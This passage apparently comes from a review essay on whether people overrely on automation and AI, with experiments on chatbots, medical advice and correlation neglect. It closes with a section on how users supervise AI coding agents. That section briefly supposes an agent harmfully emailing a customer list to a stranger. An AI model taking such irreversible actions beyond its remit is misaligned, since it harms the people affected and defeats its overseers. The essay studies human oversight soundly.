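| Bailey and Scerbo | Reliability, complexity, experience | Measured as monitoring performance | Not the focus | Rated by participants |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Degree of automation | No detectable difference between aids; lower than without an aid | Fewer than without an aid | Not the focus |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | The aid's record | Higher after an early failure | Not the focus | Fell after a failure, then recovered |
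| Dell’Acqua | AI accuracy | Probably lower with better AI | About equal | Inferred from following the AI |
| Holbrook and colleagues | The robot's appearance | Not reported separately | More after the robot disagreed | Far above actual reliability |

In the life-support simulation, students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of the ordinary faults at the first attempt. That rate comes to about 1.7 wrong diagnoses each over 19 faults, the 18 that the aid diagnosed correctly and the one it didn't. Students with an aid got almost all of the 18 right and followed its final, wrong diagnosis 43% of the time, which comes to about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each. They were much worse at catching the aid's error but made about a quarter as many errors overall. If they had kept missing 43% of its errors, the aid could have been wrong on one fault in five before they did worse than students without one.

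Overall, the recruiters made about 246 wrong decisions per 1,000 with the worse AI and 256 with the better one, a small difference. The gains from better advice disappeared, but there is no good evidence that the better AI made their decisions worse overall.

Only Holbrook and colleagues clearly found that people's trust exceeded the machine's actual reliability. In their second experiment, people rated the robot's competence at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "good", and their own at 2.85. The robot did no better than chance, while people's own first answers were right 65% of the time. This is overtrust, but the researchers didn't test a better robot to see whether the gap between trust and reliability would grow.

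The missing experiment would give people machines of widely different reliability, ask them to estimate how often each one errs, and count the errors they miss. This is hard to do with very reliable machines. A machine that is right 99.9% of the time makes about ten errors in 10,000 outputs, and checking those outputs at a minute each would take a participant more than 160 hours. Researchers usually include only one error per person, so they can compare catch rates only between groups. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 50%, they would need nearly 400 people in each group, while Manzey and colleagues had 14.

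## What studies of language models and AI agents show

The four views also differ on whether people can tell when a machine is wrong. Errors are harder to spot in language models than in older aids, because a wrong answer can read as fluently as a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also ask chatbots for personal advice, which often has no agreed right answer. Experimenters therefore mostly use questions with known answers. Most have also tested only one model at one time, so their results can show that overreliance exists but not that it grows as models improve.

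### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing a specific job to a tool, such as a calculator. In three experiments, they gave a total of 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

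In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with equal confidence.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the difference only to some extent.

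People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These average about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still left people slightly better off than no chatbot, because they were often wrong on their own. If people had used it the same way, a chatbot that was right on only about 36% of the puzzles would have left them no worse off overall.

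But these people could have done much better, because such puzzles are easy to check. For example, if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, a rise more than twice as large as the improvement in their accuracy. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who faced more wrong answers.

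Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, which is the looser definition of overreliance. Someone who reached the wrong answer of 10 cents on the bat-and-ball puzzle by her own reasoning, and then saw the chatbot agree, would still count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway.

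Time pressure explains little of this behaviour. In the second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers, and people with no limit followed 74.6%. However, when people with the limit rejected a wrong answer, they replaced it with another wrong one more often than people without the limit did.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. If they had only become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its right answers too, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still followed most of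 the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show how much effect either would have had alone.

These experiments show that people overrely on a chatbot even when they could check its answers. None of them varied the chatbot's overall error rate, so they don't show whether people would overrely more on a better one.

### Saying "I don't know"

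An operator who can't tell whether a machine is right may still be able to decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline.

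The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, in which the AI's answers were always wrong, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third and fourth experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI, and in the fifth its answer appeared automatically.

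| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When nothing was at stake, wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the fall in "I don't know" answers was not clearly a mistake. With money at stake, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people who could use the AI did much worse by that standard and would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

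Participants who used AI also didn't realise how badly they were doing. When no money was at stake, participants in the third experiment rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, although those with AI were right only 10% of the time. This is strong evidence of overtrust on these questions.

The study provides much less evidence about whether people trust AI too much in general. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions, so someone who had found chatbots reliable on facts about films could reasonably expect another good answer.

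Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right about the others. People who were just as willing to answer would have made fewer mistakes with one of those models. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

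People were somewhat more cautious when money was at stake. In the third experiment, those with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for the rest. In the fourth, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. In the fifth, where everyone saw the advice, money doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, presumably because people ignored the advice more often. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this.

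Payment could hardly have made people less accurate here, because the advice was almost always wrong and ignoring it was bound to help. In ordinary use, where much of the advice is right, a person who asks for less of it may become less accurate. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but they received feedback as well as payment.

### Long explanations, extra work and faulty medical advice

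*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People overestimated how often the model was right when they read its usual explanations, and their confidence was worse than the model's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

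Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. Part of the overtrust therefore came from the wording, so a company could reduce it without making its model more accurate, or increase it by making its model wordier. The study found overtrust and identified one of its causes, but it wasn't designed to test whether overtrust grows with capability.

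People may also recognise a wrong answer and accept it anyway. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment, cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People with favourable attitudes to AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics.

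The extra work that follows a rejection can also discourage people from rejecting an AI's answer. A nurse who can check a dose in seconds may still hesitate to reject it if she then has to work out the right one and write a report. More capable AI could strengthen this effect if people hand it larger jobs, since a person who rejects a 40-page analysis has much more to redo than one who rejects a single number. But the experiment varied the extra work and not the AI's capability, so it supports only the claim that extra work discourages rejection.

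*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, which is the best comparison with the older studies of professionals. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

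Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. However, the trial can't show how much harm the bad advice did, because no group worked without AI. Even a doctor who ignored the bad advice completely would have had to solve three cases without the good advice that her colleagues received.

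### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone can know exactly how reliable a machine is and still draw too much confidence from it. Suppose a nurse calculates a dose from the weight in a patient's chart, and the software recommends the same dose. She takes this as independent confirmation, but the software used the same chart, so if someone typed the weight wrongly, both doses are wrong. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

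Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put this into a mathematical model. Let h and a measure how informative the worker's evidence and the AI's evidence are, λ the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has, and β the weight she gives to the AI. If she ignores the overlap, her chance of choosing correctly between two answers is

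Φ[(h + βa) / √(2(h + β²a + 2βλa))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last term under the square root, 2βλa, is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice.

Kong and colleagues conclude that a more capable AI can make such a worker less accurate. This sounds like direct support for the view that better machines cause more trouble, but the formula supports it only for weak machines. For example, take a worker who is right 76% of the time alone, already has 90% of the AI's evidence, and gives the AI full weight (β = 1):

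| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the worker with the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 76.0% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.0% |
| 76% | 76.6% |

As the AI improves from useless to mediocre, the worker loses about one percentage point, but every improvement after that helps her. The same pattern holds at other levels of trust and overlap. In this formula, further improvement always starts to help before the AI's evidence is half as informative as the worker's. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the most advanced systems to do the most harm.

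The formula complicates the advice to match trust to performance. In the second row of the table, the worker's accuracy would return to 76.0% if she gave the AI only a quarter of the weight. Too little trust can partly cancel the effect of counting evidence twice, so correcting only the distrust would make her less accurate. A hospital could instead reduce the overlap, for instance by having the software use a new patient weight from the bed's scales.

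### A weaker model and a stronger one

Kong and colleagues also compared how people used two models of different ability. They used data from *ChatBench*, an experiment by Serina Chang and others in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered a question alone, saw an AI's response, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters randomly assigned each worker to GPT-4o or the smaller, weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

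Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 workers. Overall, workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI.

| | Llama-3.1-8b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Worker with the AI | 79.5% | 85.1% |

Workers gave better final answers with GPT-4o, the stronger model, than with Llama, but they would have done better still by always following GPT-4o. For every 1,000 questions, they changed 33 more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Workers with Llama did the reverse, correcting eight more answers per 1,000 than they made wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

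This is the opposite of what we would expect if a better model made people too trusting. Workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal decision-maker would have. They also behaved much the same way with both models, which Lee and See would call poor resolution, so most of the difference in results came from the models themselves. If people don't adjust their reliance to a model's quality, they will tend to underuse a good model more than a mediocre one.

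A simulation by Kong and colleagues fits the view that better machines make errors harder to spot. They tested a rule that chose between the worker's first answer and the AI's, using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time, while the rule chose its answer about 92% of the time. Using the rule would have raised workers' accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule would have reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not use, and Kong and colleagues think this helped them judge Llama's answers. If so, reading the reasoning was more useful with Llama, the weaker model. But Llama's answers were also wrong nearly twice as often, which gave workers more chances to benefit from good judgement.

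This comparison isn't an adequate test of whether overtrust grows with capability. It includes only two models, both released in 2024, which differ in style as well as accuracy. Workers had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which experiments on remedies suggest reduces overreliance. Results from multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence about overtrust in long reports or computer programs. And neither a worker's final accuracy nor the weight she gives an AI measures the share of its errors she caught.

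Upgrading an AI can also do harm without increasing people's trust in it, because they may keep checking for the old version's mistakes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a 2019 paper by Gagan Bansal and others that Kong and colleagues cite, found that a more accurate AI could make a team perform worse.

Records of real incidents don't establish whether more capable AI increases overreliance either. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. The number of reports involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI became more widespread, but they describe its share of all incidents as sustained over the decade. If more capable AI had made overreliance much worse than other problems, that share might have risen. But people may report overreliance more or less often than other failures,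 and the database doesn't record how many people used AI without incident.

### Supervising AI agents

The operator of an agent has to decide when to check its work, as well as whether an answer is right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this using records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve its actions one at a time or let it run automatically, and they can interrupt it while it works.

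New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

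An approval may involve almost no checking, so fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions, two of them harmful. One user is asked to approve every action but barely reads the requests because of what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call approval fatigue, and has a 10% chance of catching each harmful one. Another user approves nothing by hand. She blocks the agent from deleting files outside the project, runs tests on the finished program and reads the most important changes, which together give her a 60% chance of catching each harmful action. Counting approvals would make the first user look far more careful, even though the second is more likely to catch the harmful actions.

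The second user's approach works only if she can undo what the agent has done. Reading the finished work won't help if the agent has already emailed a customer list to a stranger. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would still include 8,000 irreversible ones, for which approval in advance matters most.

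The rise in interruptions is only limited evidence of good supervision, because it could have other causes. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting becomes their main way to stop it. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. And people who found the agent hard to supervise may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

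The agent can also pause to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks Claude Code did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This helps when the instructions are unclear, but it doesn't protect the user from mistakes the agent makes without showing any uncertainty. A user who gets used to being asked may even conclude that nothing is wrong when the agent doesn't ask, as the nurse did with her alerts.

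According to Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because they became complacent, or because less went wrong. If the success rate had risen from 30% to 60%, for example, failures would have fallen by 43%, slightly more than the 39% fall in interventions, and people could have been just as watchful as before.

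Capability does not seem to be the only reason people let agents work alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without the jumps one would expect at each model release if better models were the only cause. People may also have come to trust the agent more with practice, or found longer jobs to give it.

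None of these figures includes errors that nobody noticed. To learn whether people's supervision gets worse as agents improve, researchers would have to audit random samples of finished work from each version of an agent and count the mistakes that users let through.
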